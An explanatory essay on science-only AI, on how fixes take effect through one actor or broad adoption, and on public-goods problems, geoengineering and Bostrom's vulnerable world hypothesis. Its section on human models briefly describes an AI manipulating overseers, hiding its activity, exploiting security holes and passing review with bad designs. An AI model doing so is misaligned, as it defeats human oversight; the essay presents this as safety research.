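# Unilateral deployment and broad adoption: two routes by which technical fixes change outcomes

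## What is science-only AI, and why does it matter who must act on its designs?

Science-only AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would be expert in science, engineering and mathematics but know as little as possible about people. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, suggested it as a way to get much of the benefit of a very capable system with less of the danger. Today's most capable systems are close to the opposite, because they are language models that learned from an enormous body of human writing.

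A science-only AI would hand over designs, and whether a design changes anything depends on who has to act on it. In unilateral deployment, one actor puts a fix to use and the outcome changes without anyone else changing what they do. For example, a city that chlorinates its water protects every household. In broad adoption, the outcome changes only when many separate parties take up the fix or comply with it. A speed limit, for instance, protects people only if most drivers keep to it.

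### The proposal

The definition comes from Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, compared eleven ways of building advanced AI with machine learning. For each, he asked whether people would want a system that actually pursued the goal its developers train for, whether training would produce such a system, and whether the result could compete with what less careful developers build.

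He calls science-only AI "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In his proposal, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in those subjects. During training, they use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to make sure that it reasons only about such problems.

Hubinger does not claim that this guarantees a safe system. He thinks the best possible solver of science problems would likely acquire intermediate goals that put it at odds with people, but the sandbox is meant to stop such goals from forming in practice. He warns that a model that considers only its sandbox could still create another model that considers things outside it. To prevent this, developers could try to stop the model from running any search for ways to reach a goal of its own, or allow such searches only where they ignore long-run consequences.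 He expects either condition to be easier to enforce in a model that does not represent people, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become agent-like.

Two newer proposals are easy to confuse with science-only AI because their names are similar. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described "Scientist AI", which has a world model that generates theories to explain observations and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. They aim to remove goals and freedom of action, but they don't restrict the subject matter, which can include people. *AI and World Models* (2026) builds on that work with an "Engineer AI" that can only create engineering devices, such as computer programs, and must supply a workable theory of each device along with the design. This is nearer to science-only AI, but Engineer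 AI discusses with its user what the device should do, and it is hard to see how it could do that without some grasp of what users mean.

### Why keep people out of the model

A human model is an AI's knowledge of how people think, what they want and how they will respond. Much safety research relies on such models, since an AI that serves human wishes seems to need to know what those wishes are. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and MIRI, gave reasons for caution. Their main worry is that human models could make the system's work harder to check.

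Suppose developers want an AI to design a new city's mass transit system. To decide whether to trust it with the real city, they first run it on invented data, and it produces sensible routes, good metrics and persuasive arguments. If the system has no model of humans, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, because the system had little to work from except facts about transit. If it does have one, its knowledge of what people approve of has also shaped the design, so the reviewers' approval is weaker evidence.

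In a made-up example, half of all candidate designs are good, and every good design looks good to reviewers. If 5 percent of the bad designs also look good, then by Bayes' rule a design that passes review is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95 percent. If the AI's knowledge of the reviewers raises the share of bad designs that pass to 60 percent, that probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5 percent, and the reviewers would notice no difference. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

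They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. Developers who reject odd designs and rework the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that pass. They think this selection pressure is weaker because it operates only between versions of the system, not throughout its training.

Their other main reason is the risk of manipulation. A good psychological model of the people involved would make it much easier for a system to hide its activity, find holes in its developers' security or mislead its overseers. If a programming error reversed the sign of a system's objective, so that it sought the opposite of what its designers intended, the result would probably be worse for an objective about human preferences than for one about solving puzzles. They also raise the possibility that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

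Avoiding human models is difficult, as they admit. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. People state most tasks vaguely, and making a vague request precise seems to take some understanding of the person who made it. Supervision also gives the system information about people, since a person who grades its reasoning step by step teaches it something about how that person judges. The two authors do not present their case as decisive, but they think developers should decide early whether to use human models, since a human model is worth building only if it is done very well.

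### From a design to an effect

A science-only AI produces a proof, a molecule or a blueprint. Hubinger's examples are protein folding and nanotechnology. Kumar and Garrabrant mention theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing, and their question of how anyone would get from such a solution to a better future has become a standing objection to the idea. Someone still has to act on the output. A transit blueprint, for example, needs a city government with money, land and a builder.

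A drug now in trials shows how many people this can involve. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to pick a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule against it, rentosertib. The company's software may or may not meet Hubinger's definition, but a science-only AI would produce this sort of molecule. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that a Beijing hospital had given the first patient a dose in a Phase III trial, the large late-stage test that normally comes before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects final approval three to four years after the start of this phase, if conditions are favourable.

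City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the study involves 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites, treats each patient for 52 weeks and is due to run until the end of 2029. It also cites a remark by Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, that the field has good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins but not of patients. Levitt was talking about bodies, and a human model in the sense above is about minds, but his remark explains why nobody can skip the trial. For the molecule to have any effect on the disease, patients must volunteer, hospitals must take part, a regulator must approve the drug, a manufacturer must make it and doctors must prescribe it.

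### Three tests for any fix

Three questions help to place a fix between unilateral deployment and broad adoption:

- Does the outcome change if everyone else carries on as before?
- Can others undo it?
- Does it need their continued cooperation?

Software repairs are a good test case because anyone can copy a repair for free, leaving only the question of whether people use it. Log4j is free software that records what a computer system is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. In late 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported a flaw that let an attacker run code on a machine by getting a crafted message into its log. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. According to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Apache Software Foundation,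 the non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j, released a corrected version on 10 December, sixteen days after the engineer's email.

If everyone else carries on as before after the new version is released, every system with the old one stays open to attack. The volunteers could not notify the owners, because there was no full list of customers or of the products that contained Log4j. Each organisation had to search its own machines, and one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the job.

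The answer is different for a narrower outcome. A firm that upgrades its servers is safer as soon as it does so, whatever other firms do, except for any vulnerable copies inside products it buys from others. The same fix can make one firm safe while the internet remains unsafe, so the outcome has to be specified before the question can be answered.

**Others can undo a fix,** mostly by accident. Tenable (2022), a company that sells tools for finding such flaws, reported that 10 percent of the machines and programs it tested had the flaw in December 2021 and 2.5 percent in October 2022. Of those still vulnerable in October, 29 percent had been fully repaired and then had the flaw come back, typically as organisations added new equipment. Tenable's headline figure, that 72 percent of organisations remained vulnerable, is much higher because an organisation counts as vulnerable until it has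 dealt with everything it owns. Within one organisation, security is close to what economists call a weakest-link problem, where the smallest effort anyone makes determines the result, unlike a best-shot problem, where the largest single effort does.

**It needs continued cooperation** for years. Sonatype, another security company, runs Maven Central, the public store from which Java programmers download components, so it can count downloads. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports 299,643,258 downloads of Log4j that year. About 13 percent of them, some 40 million, were versions with the flaw, almost four years after the repair came out. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) puts the share at between 8 and 29 percent across ten countries with many developers, and mainly attributes this to programmers' habit of adding a component once and never looking at it again.

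Both companies sell protection against this kind of problem, and a download doesn't necessarily mean a server is exposed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no commercial interest, found less exploitation by mid-2022 than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. It still expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "a decade or longer".

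### Between the two ends

For the internet as a whole, the Log4j fix falls near the broad-adoption end on all three questions. For many fixes, the answers are mixed. Nobody can undo a published proof, and it needs no upkeep, but it changes nothing outside mathematics until someone applies it. If rentosertib works, it will help the patient who takes it even if no one else does. But that patient has to take it every day, a company has to keep making it, and a regulator could withdraw it.

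The answers also come in degrees. It matters whether a fix needs three other parties or three million, and whether undoing it would take an afternoon or a decade. Sorting fixes into two categories would hide these differences, so it makes more sense to place them on a range.

One case in the middle of the range that recurs in debates about technology and risk is the chokepoint actor, a firm or state whose single decision automatically affects a large share of users or rivals. For example, if the operator of a store like Maven Central withdrew the flawed versions of Log4j, it would immediately affect every programmer who downloads from it. A government order is weaker because its recipients still have to carry it out. In December 2021 the US cybersecurity agency gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw, but the agencies had to do the work themselves.

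Some biological fixes spread on their own. A gene drive, for example, is a genetic element that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population after one group releases it. No one else has to cooperate, and anyone who objects may find it hard to reverse.

Verification technology falls between unilateral deployment and broad adoption for a different reason. It lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust that party. A single laboratory can invent such a tool, but the tool has no effect until at least two parties have an agreement to check.

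## When can one actor's effort settle an outcome for everyone?

The Log4j repair made each firm that installed it safer, but some outcomes are shared by everyone. An asteroid hits the Earth or misses it, and the planet has only one average temperature. Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. How far one actor can settle such an outcome depends on how everyone's efforts combine.

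### Maximum, minimum and sum

Economists traditionally assumed that efforts simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that other rules matter in practice too. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n actors, and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets, then:

- in a best-shot problem, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), so only the largest effort counts
- in a weakest-link problem, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), so only the smallest effort counts
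- in a summed problem, X = x₁ + … + xₙ, so every effort counts

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) divides the problems that states share in a similar way. Asteroid defence is one of its best-shot cases. If one state can push an approaching asteroid off course, everyone on Earth is safe, and a weaker attempt by another state adds nothing. NASA tested the basic method in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed its orbit around a larger one. Barrett writes that states can supply such goods "unilaterally or minilaterally", meaning alone or in a small group. They may still argue over who pays, since every government would prefer another to do it.

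Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem. As long as the virus circulated in one country, travellers could carry it to others, so even countries that had got rid of it had to keep vaccinating. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Technology helped because it reached the countries with the weakest health services. Freeze-dried vaccine survived the heat, and health workers could quickly learn to use a forked needle.

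The effect of cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total cut across all countries, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. A large emitter can do more than a small one, but no country emits so much that its cuts alone would stop global warming.

Suppose five states make efforts of 9, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and a science-only AI designs a tool that adds 3 to the effort of any state that has it. The results depend on who gets the tool:

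| Who has the tool | Efforts | Best shot | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| The strongest state | 12, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
| The weakest state | 9, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| All five | 12, 5, 5, 4, 3 | 12 | 3 | 29 |

If only the strongest state has the tool, the best-shot outcome rises by a third and the sum by about a fifth, but the weakest-link outcome doesn't change. If only the weakest state has it, the weakest-link outcome rises only from 0 to 1, because a different state is now the weakest. The weakest-link outcome rises by the full 3 only when all four weaker states have the tool, whether or not the strongest state does.

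Many real problems fall between the best-shot and weakest-link rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats these two rules, which come from Hirshleifer, as the extremes of a wider family. In a "weaker-link" problem, small efforts affect the outcome more than large ones but don't fully determine it. For example, a country with poor disease surveillance endangers its neighbours, but their own defences still help protect them. The family also includes "better-shot" problems, in which large efforts matter more than small ones without deciding everything.

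One formula for such cases is X = (x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)^(1/p). It gives the plain sum when p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. In a better-shot case with p = 2, giving the tool to the strongest state raises X by 30 percent, from 9.5 to 12.4. In a weaker-link case with p = ½, it raises X by 14 percent.

All these figures assume that nobody changes their effort in response to the tool, which is often wrong. If the strongest state goes up to 12 and the three middle states do 3 less between them, the sum is back at 14. This is free riding, where people leave the effort to others. In theory it should be worst in best-shot problems, where a small effort is wasted if someone else makes a larger one. It should be mildest in weakest-link problems, where anyone who does less lowers the result for themselves too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison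 and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with players who moved in turn, and the results strongly supported the theory.

Unlike players in a laboratory game, a government in a weakest-link problem may be unable to do its part. A country without clinics isn't free riding, and richer states then have a reason to pay for its clinics.

### When one actor can do too much

The three formulas assume that everyone wants more of the good. Everyone wants the asteroid to miss, but governments may well disagree about how cool the planet should be. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) uses the term "free driver" for a problem of this kind. When an effect is cheap enough for one actor to impose on everyone, whoever wants the most of it sets the level. The result is too much of the effect, whereas free riding leads to too little of a good.

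Weitzman's example was stratospheric aerosol injection, the most discussed form of solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, over the tropics or subtropics. The gas would form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect some sunlight back into space. According to Weitzman, a useful sunshade would block about 1 percent of incoming sunlight. The stratosphere is so dry that rain doesn't wash the droplets out, and strong winds spread them around the world. They would last one to two years, according to SRM360's explainer *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*.

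Volcanoes provide the best evidence that putting particles in the stratosphere would cool the planet. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 put sulphur into the stratosphere and, by the estimate Weitzman cites, cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C over the next year or two. The size of the effect is less certain for a deliberate programme. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts 2026), an interview with Dakota Gruener of the research organisation Reflective, mentions a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. Particles would do nothing about ocean acidification, and they could deplete ozone and change regional weather.

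In Weitzman's model, each nation has a preferred amount of cooling, any nation can add particles at no cost, and nobody can take them out. Total cooling therefore ends up at the highest amount any nation wants. This is the best-shot formula applied to what nations want instead of what they can do. If five nations want 9, 2, 2, 1 and 0 units of cooling, all five get 9.

To find a fairer level, Weitzman assumed that a unit of cooling too much hurts a nation three times as much as a unit too little. A nation that wants x and gets y loses ¾(y − x) if y is too high and ¼(x − y) if it is too low. Adding up the losses of the five nations gives:

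- 23.25 at level 9
- 4 at level 2
- 3.25 at level 1
- 3.5 at level 0

The best level for the group is therefore 1. In this example, even a complete ban would be far better than letting the most eager nation decide.

Weitzman proved that a voting rule can select the best level. Any increase needs the approval of three-quarters of the world's population, and any decrease needs the approval of a quarter. The level stays at 1 because only three of the five nations, with 60 percent of the population, want to raise it to 2, and only one, with 20 percent, wants to lower it to 0.

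Weitzman's proof requires every nation to weigh too much cooling against too little in the same way. A country whose crops are failing in the heat would probably not accept the three-to-one ratio, and Weitzman admits he chose it somewhat arbitrarily. He also calls the proposal naive, because binding international votes have very few precedents. But he thinks an agreement on cooling might be easier to reach than one on emissions, since governments wouldn't have to divide a large bill.

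The free-driver problem resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the most over-optimistic of several well-meaning actors tends to decide for everyone. But free drivers can clash even if they agree on all the facts.

### How cheap is a sunshade, and who could build one?

Weitzman's argument depends on the cost being negligible for a nation. He used an estimate of around $8 billion a year for offsetting the heating projected for this century. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith, 2020) puts the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of warming avoided. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit* gives a range of $10 billion to $20 billion a year at scale. These are direct costs and exclude any damage from side effects.

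What a programme needs changes greatly with its size. SRM360 describes three cases:

- **A stunt.** Someone could buy and modify a business jet for around $30 million and release five tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which would have no meaningful effect on the climate.
- **An Arctic programme.** Modified airliners could cool the planet by 0.1°C by releasing about 2 million tonnes a year. This would cost billions of dollars a year and take at least a decade to prepare.
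- **A planetary programme.** Cooling of 1°C would take roughly 12 million tonnes a year and hundreds of new high-altitude aircraft. This would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, and the preparation would take at least two decades.

Weitzman thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could build a sunshade if nobody opposed it. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, found fewer candidates for achieving 1°C of cooling by 2050. The aircraft don't exist, and the paper identifies only ten states with the aerospace industry to develop them: the US, France, Germany, the UK, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Horton, Smith and Keith expect manufacturers to follow their governments' wishes because they rely on government money and contracts. They think only the US and China are powerful enough to go ahead against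 strong opposition.

A large atmospheric spraying programme would be impossible to keep secret. In Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?*, Smith says that even the first year of a programme he had studied would involve 4,000 unusually high flights by airliner-sized aircraft. Once others noticed, he says, they could deter it. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026) also reported a finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

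Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Smith wrote the 2020 cost study and co-wrote the paper on who could deploy, and Horton co-wrote the SRM360 explainer. Horton and colleagues call their scenario extreme and don't consider it sensible. A slower or smaller programme would need fewer aircraft, so more states might manage it.

### What companies and governments have done

As of late 2026, companies had gone further than governments in trying to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, though only on a tiny scale. Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, launches balloons that carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and sells "Cooling Credits" to pay for them. SRM360 classes these launches as micro-scale and says balloons of this kind can't feasibly be scaled up.

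Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, in 2023. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that it has raised $75 million. The company is developing its own reflective particles, along with systems to spread them from aircraft and monitor them, and it wants governments as customers. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that it planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026. Critics, including Cornell University researcher Douglas MacMartin, think it is moving much too fast and revealing too little about its materials.

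Governments have mostly paid for research. WAMC's *Young scientists and geoengineering* (2026) describes the millions of dollars the UK committed in 2025 as the first significant investment by a state funding body. In October 2026, a balloon programme run by the German and Swedish space agencies carried a student experiment testing whether chalk dust would make a suitable reflector, according to a German press release, *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen* (2026).

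International rules on geoengineering are limited. According to IO+, a de facto moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity covers large-scale use but doesn't explicitly prohibit small commercial experiments. Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* recounts Switzerland's failed attempt to get the United Nations to regulate geoengineering.

Researchers disagree about how to proceed with solar geoengineering. A few years ago, hundreds of them signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of research on it. But in October 2026, more than 250 people attended a closed three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found the field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

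### When a problem changes type

A problem can move from one type to another when a technology gets cheaper. Suppose that cooling the planet costs $18 billion a year and that six countries would each gain $5 billion a year from it. None of them would pay for it alone, but together they would gain $30 billion, so they have a reason to form a group and split the bill. If the cost drops to $4 billion, any one of them would gain by going ahead alone, even if the rest of the world objected. When countries cut emissions, the planet's temperature depends on the sum of their efforts, but cheap enough cooling could create a free-driver problem, in which the difficulty is getting countries to hold back.

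Someone would also have to keep replacing the particles for decades, because they fall out of the stratosphere within a couple of years and carbon dioxide lasts much longer. Weitzman cites calculations that if all emissions stopped, about 70 percent of the peak excess carbon dioxide would remain after 100 years, and about 40 percent after 1,000. If countries masked a lot of warming this way and then stopped because of a war or a financial collapse, temperatures would rise very quickly. Climate scientists call this termination shock.

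One capable state is enough to maintain the sunshade in any given year, but over a century some state has to do so every year. In the notation above, the outcome is the minimum over the years of the maximum over the states, so a best-shot problem in each year becomes a weakest-link problem over time. Ten capable states would help only if another state had aircraft ready when the first one stopped. Smallpox eradication didn't have this problem, because countries could stop routine vaccination once the virus was gone. A gene drive wouldn't need yearly replacement either, because it would copy itself from one generation to the next.

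The free-driver result also depends on whether others can counteract the effect. Weitzman assumed that the cooling would be difficult to reverse, so in his model the most eager nation gets its way. If every nation could freely reverse what another did, the model would have no stable outcome. But opponents don't need to remove the particles if they can stop the planes or put enough pressure on the government that it gives up. If the nation that wanted 9 units of cooling was a middling power and both superpowers wanted much less, it probably wouldn't get 9.

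SRM360's *Unilateral deployment* argues that even powerful countries would face constraints that give them less reason to deploy solar geoengineering alone. Horton and colleagues think the US and China could stop any of the other eight states capable of deploying it, but that nobody can know in the abstract whether they could stop each other. They treat their conclusions as provisional and recommend that the two countries start discussing the technology, including through informal diplomacy and scientific collaboration.

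## Why can one actor cause a catastrophe when preventing it takes nearly everyone?

Few states could build a sunshade, so diplomats could at least list the governments they would have to persuade. A technology that let any one of thousands of people kill millions would be much harder to control, because preventing the harm would mean stopping all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's theory of technological risk helps explain this imbalance.

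### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do moderate harm or a mix of harm and good, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

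Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half as large a share of the world's population.

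The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

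Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes

His main example starts from real history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. The energy itself is cheap: Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices.

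Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could persuade his colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, it would have to close university physics departments without saying why. Some of the banned researchers, with plenty of time to think, would guess the reason and tell others. Careless staff would leak the secret, and scientists in other countries would discover it for themselves.

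The government could instead try to ban glass and seize batteries, but broken panes and hidden stocks would remain everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities may execute anyone they find with banned materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

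The danger in this story comes from hundreds of people who each destroy a city without needing to coordinate, since none of them could destroy civilisation alone. Bostrom therefore considers both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

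He calls this kind of vulnerability Type-1. His other examples are:

- **Safe first strike (Type-2a).** A few powerful states can cause devastation and have a reason to do it. If missile submarines were easy to track, for instance, neither side in the Cold War could have relied on being able to retaliate, and each would have been tempted to strike first.
- **Worse global warming (Type-2b).** Very many people each do a little harm because it benefits them. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions raise temperatures by 15°C or 20°C.
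- **Surprising strangelets (Type-0).** Well-meaning actors go ahead with something that has a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that converts the Earth into a different form of matter. Scientists do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 they expected a US hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release 6 megatons of energy, and it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one type of lithium.

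### The chance that at least one actor does it

The trouble with easy nukes is mostly arithmetic. Let N be the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe, and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 1,000 capable actors independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. A catastrophe that year is more likely than not, even though almost every actor behaves well.

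To get P below 5 percent, either p has to fall twentyfold, to about 0.005 percent, or the number of capable actors has to fall from 1,000 to about 50. Even then, a 5 percent chance each year adds up to a 40 percent chance over a decade.

Smaller improvements can achieve little. Halving p in this example lowers P from 63 to 39 percent, and with 10,000 actors it would lower P only from above 99.99 percent to 99.3 percent. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from this kind of technology by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how deadly a black ball would be. It might let one person kill a million people, everyone alive, or any number in between, a range of almost four factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers matters only if the deadliness falls within a particular factor of two, which is about 8 percent of that range on a logarithmic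 scale.

The formula assumes that attacks are independent, which is a simplification. If one attack inspired others, attacks would cluster, so the same average p would produce more years without any attack and more attacks in the bad years. The risk may also be concentrated in a few people. Bostrom thinks that if a dangerous technique at first needed specialists in one type of laboratory, better vetting of staff could make a real difference for the first few years. The same formula helps to explain the unilateralist's curse, since one misjudgement among many well-meaning actors is enough for a harmful action to go ahead.

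### The hundredth supplier

A safeguard can cover nearly everyone and still fail if the attacker can choose where to go. Suppose 100 companies sell an ingredient that an attacker needs, and 99 of them check their customers and refuse suspicious orders. An attacker who tries just one company at random will fail 99 percent of the time, but an attacker who knows which company doesn't check will succeed every time.

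When a buyer can choose among 100 companies, the safeguard is a weakest-link problem, because adoption by the first 99 does little until the last one joins them. Bostrom points to this gap in the rules on access to dangerous germs, warning that bad actors could "shop around" for lax rules because countries don't coordinate them. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA face the same problem.

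Covering 99 percent of suppliers does help against a buyer who can't tell which company is lax. A buyer who tries companies in random order will get about 50 refusals on average before finding it. If companies report refused orders to the police, the buyer will probably get caught first. So partial coverage can work if companies share reports and nobody can find out which supplier is the lax one. A public list of companies that follow the rules would make the attacker's search easier.

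### Policing every person and every state

Bostrom considers milder remedies before turning to drastic ones. Censorship doesn't stop others from rediscovering an idea, and punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. He also thinks that one actor becoming more careful would do almost nothing about easily made nuclear weapons, because the danger comes from everyone else.

Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need two things. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He estimates that monitoring the whole world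 would cost less than 1 percent of global GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

A monitoring system has to cover almost everyone because nobody knows in advance who the attackers are. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy civilization if they could and cannot be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, and a system that watched a random half of humanity would miss about half of them.

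The second requirement is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, one country without adequate controls would endanger all the others, even if it had lax controls for a good reason, such as respect for its citizens' privacy. Domestic policing also can't stop a government from launching a first strike when it has no fear of retaliation. By contrast, if global warming were worse than it is, emissions would still accumulate slowly, and it wouldn't matter much if a few polluters escaped control.

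Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball gives the world another reason to build such a system, but he doesn't say that the world should build it. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He also argues that waiting for clear evidence is risky because governments would need years to build the system. The price of $140 is hypothetical and leaves out the loss of liberty, which most opponents would consider the main drawback.

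### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. By one index of lethality per dollar, nuclear weapons were about level with the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

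This evidence counts against the idea that ordinary progress gradually gives individuals more destructive power. It is weaker evidence about a sudden discovery, which wouldn't show up in earlier data. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Fire would be unknown there, because carbon dioxide normally smothers it. But once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen says he hasn't checked the details with full calculations. He calls simple instructions of this kind that are cheap to follow "recipes for ruin", and considers it an open question whether any exist on Earth.

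Hanson also worries that policy built around very unlikely disasters will be bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Extreme scenarios can be arguments for less government too, since a permanent world tyranny would be a catastrophe. He wants people to look as hard for unfamiliar dangers of stronger governance as Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously but is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy. He doesn't offer a design for an alternative, but he suggests research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it detected catastrophic threats and left people at least as free as they are now. He notes that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, so there should be room for improvement.

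### Steering research towards defence

Researchers usually have some idea of what they are looking for, so invention is less random than drawing from an urn. Bostrom recognises this and recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything, the order matters, because a vaccine is much more useful before an outbreak than after it. Bostrom advises scientists to avoid work on laser methods of enriching uranium and choose work such as monitoring disease outbreaks instead.

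In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further, arguing that researchers should map which technologies lead to which others, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who can know what tends to fail without knowing every part in detail. He also proposes reducing the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarian movements, since he believes they radicalise many of its members. The Ye Wenjie of the title is a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father.

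Publishing a detailed map of black balls could be dangerous because it would be useful to attackers, and avoiding the marked areas would require every laboratory to cooperate. In contrast, one funder or laboratory can speed up a defence alone, and so could a company that chose which problems to give a science-only AI. Nielsen worries that few of them have a financial reason to do so. Safety is partly a public good, and he expects markets to supply too little of it. He suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax.

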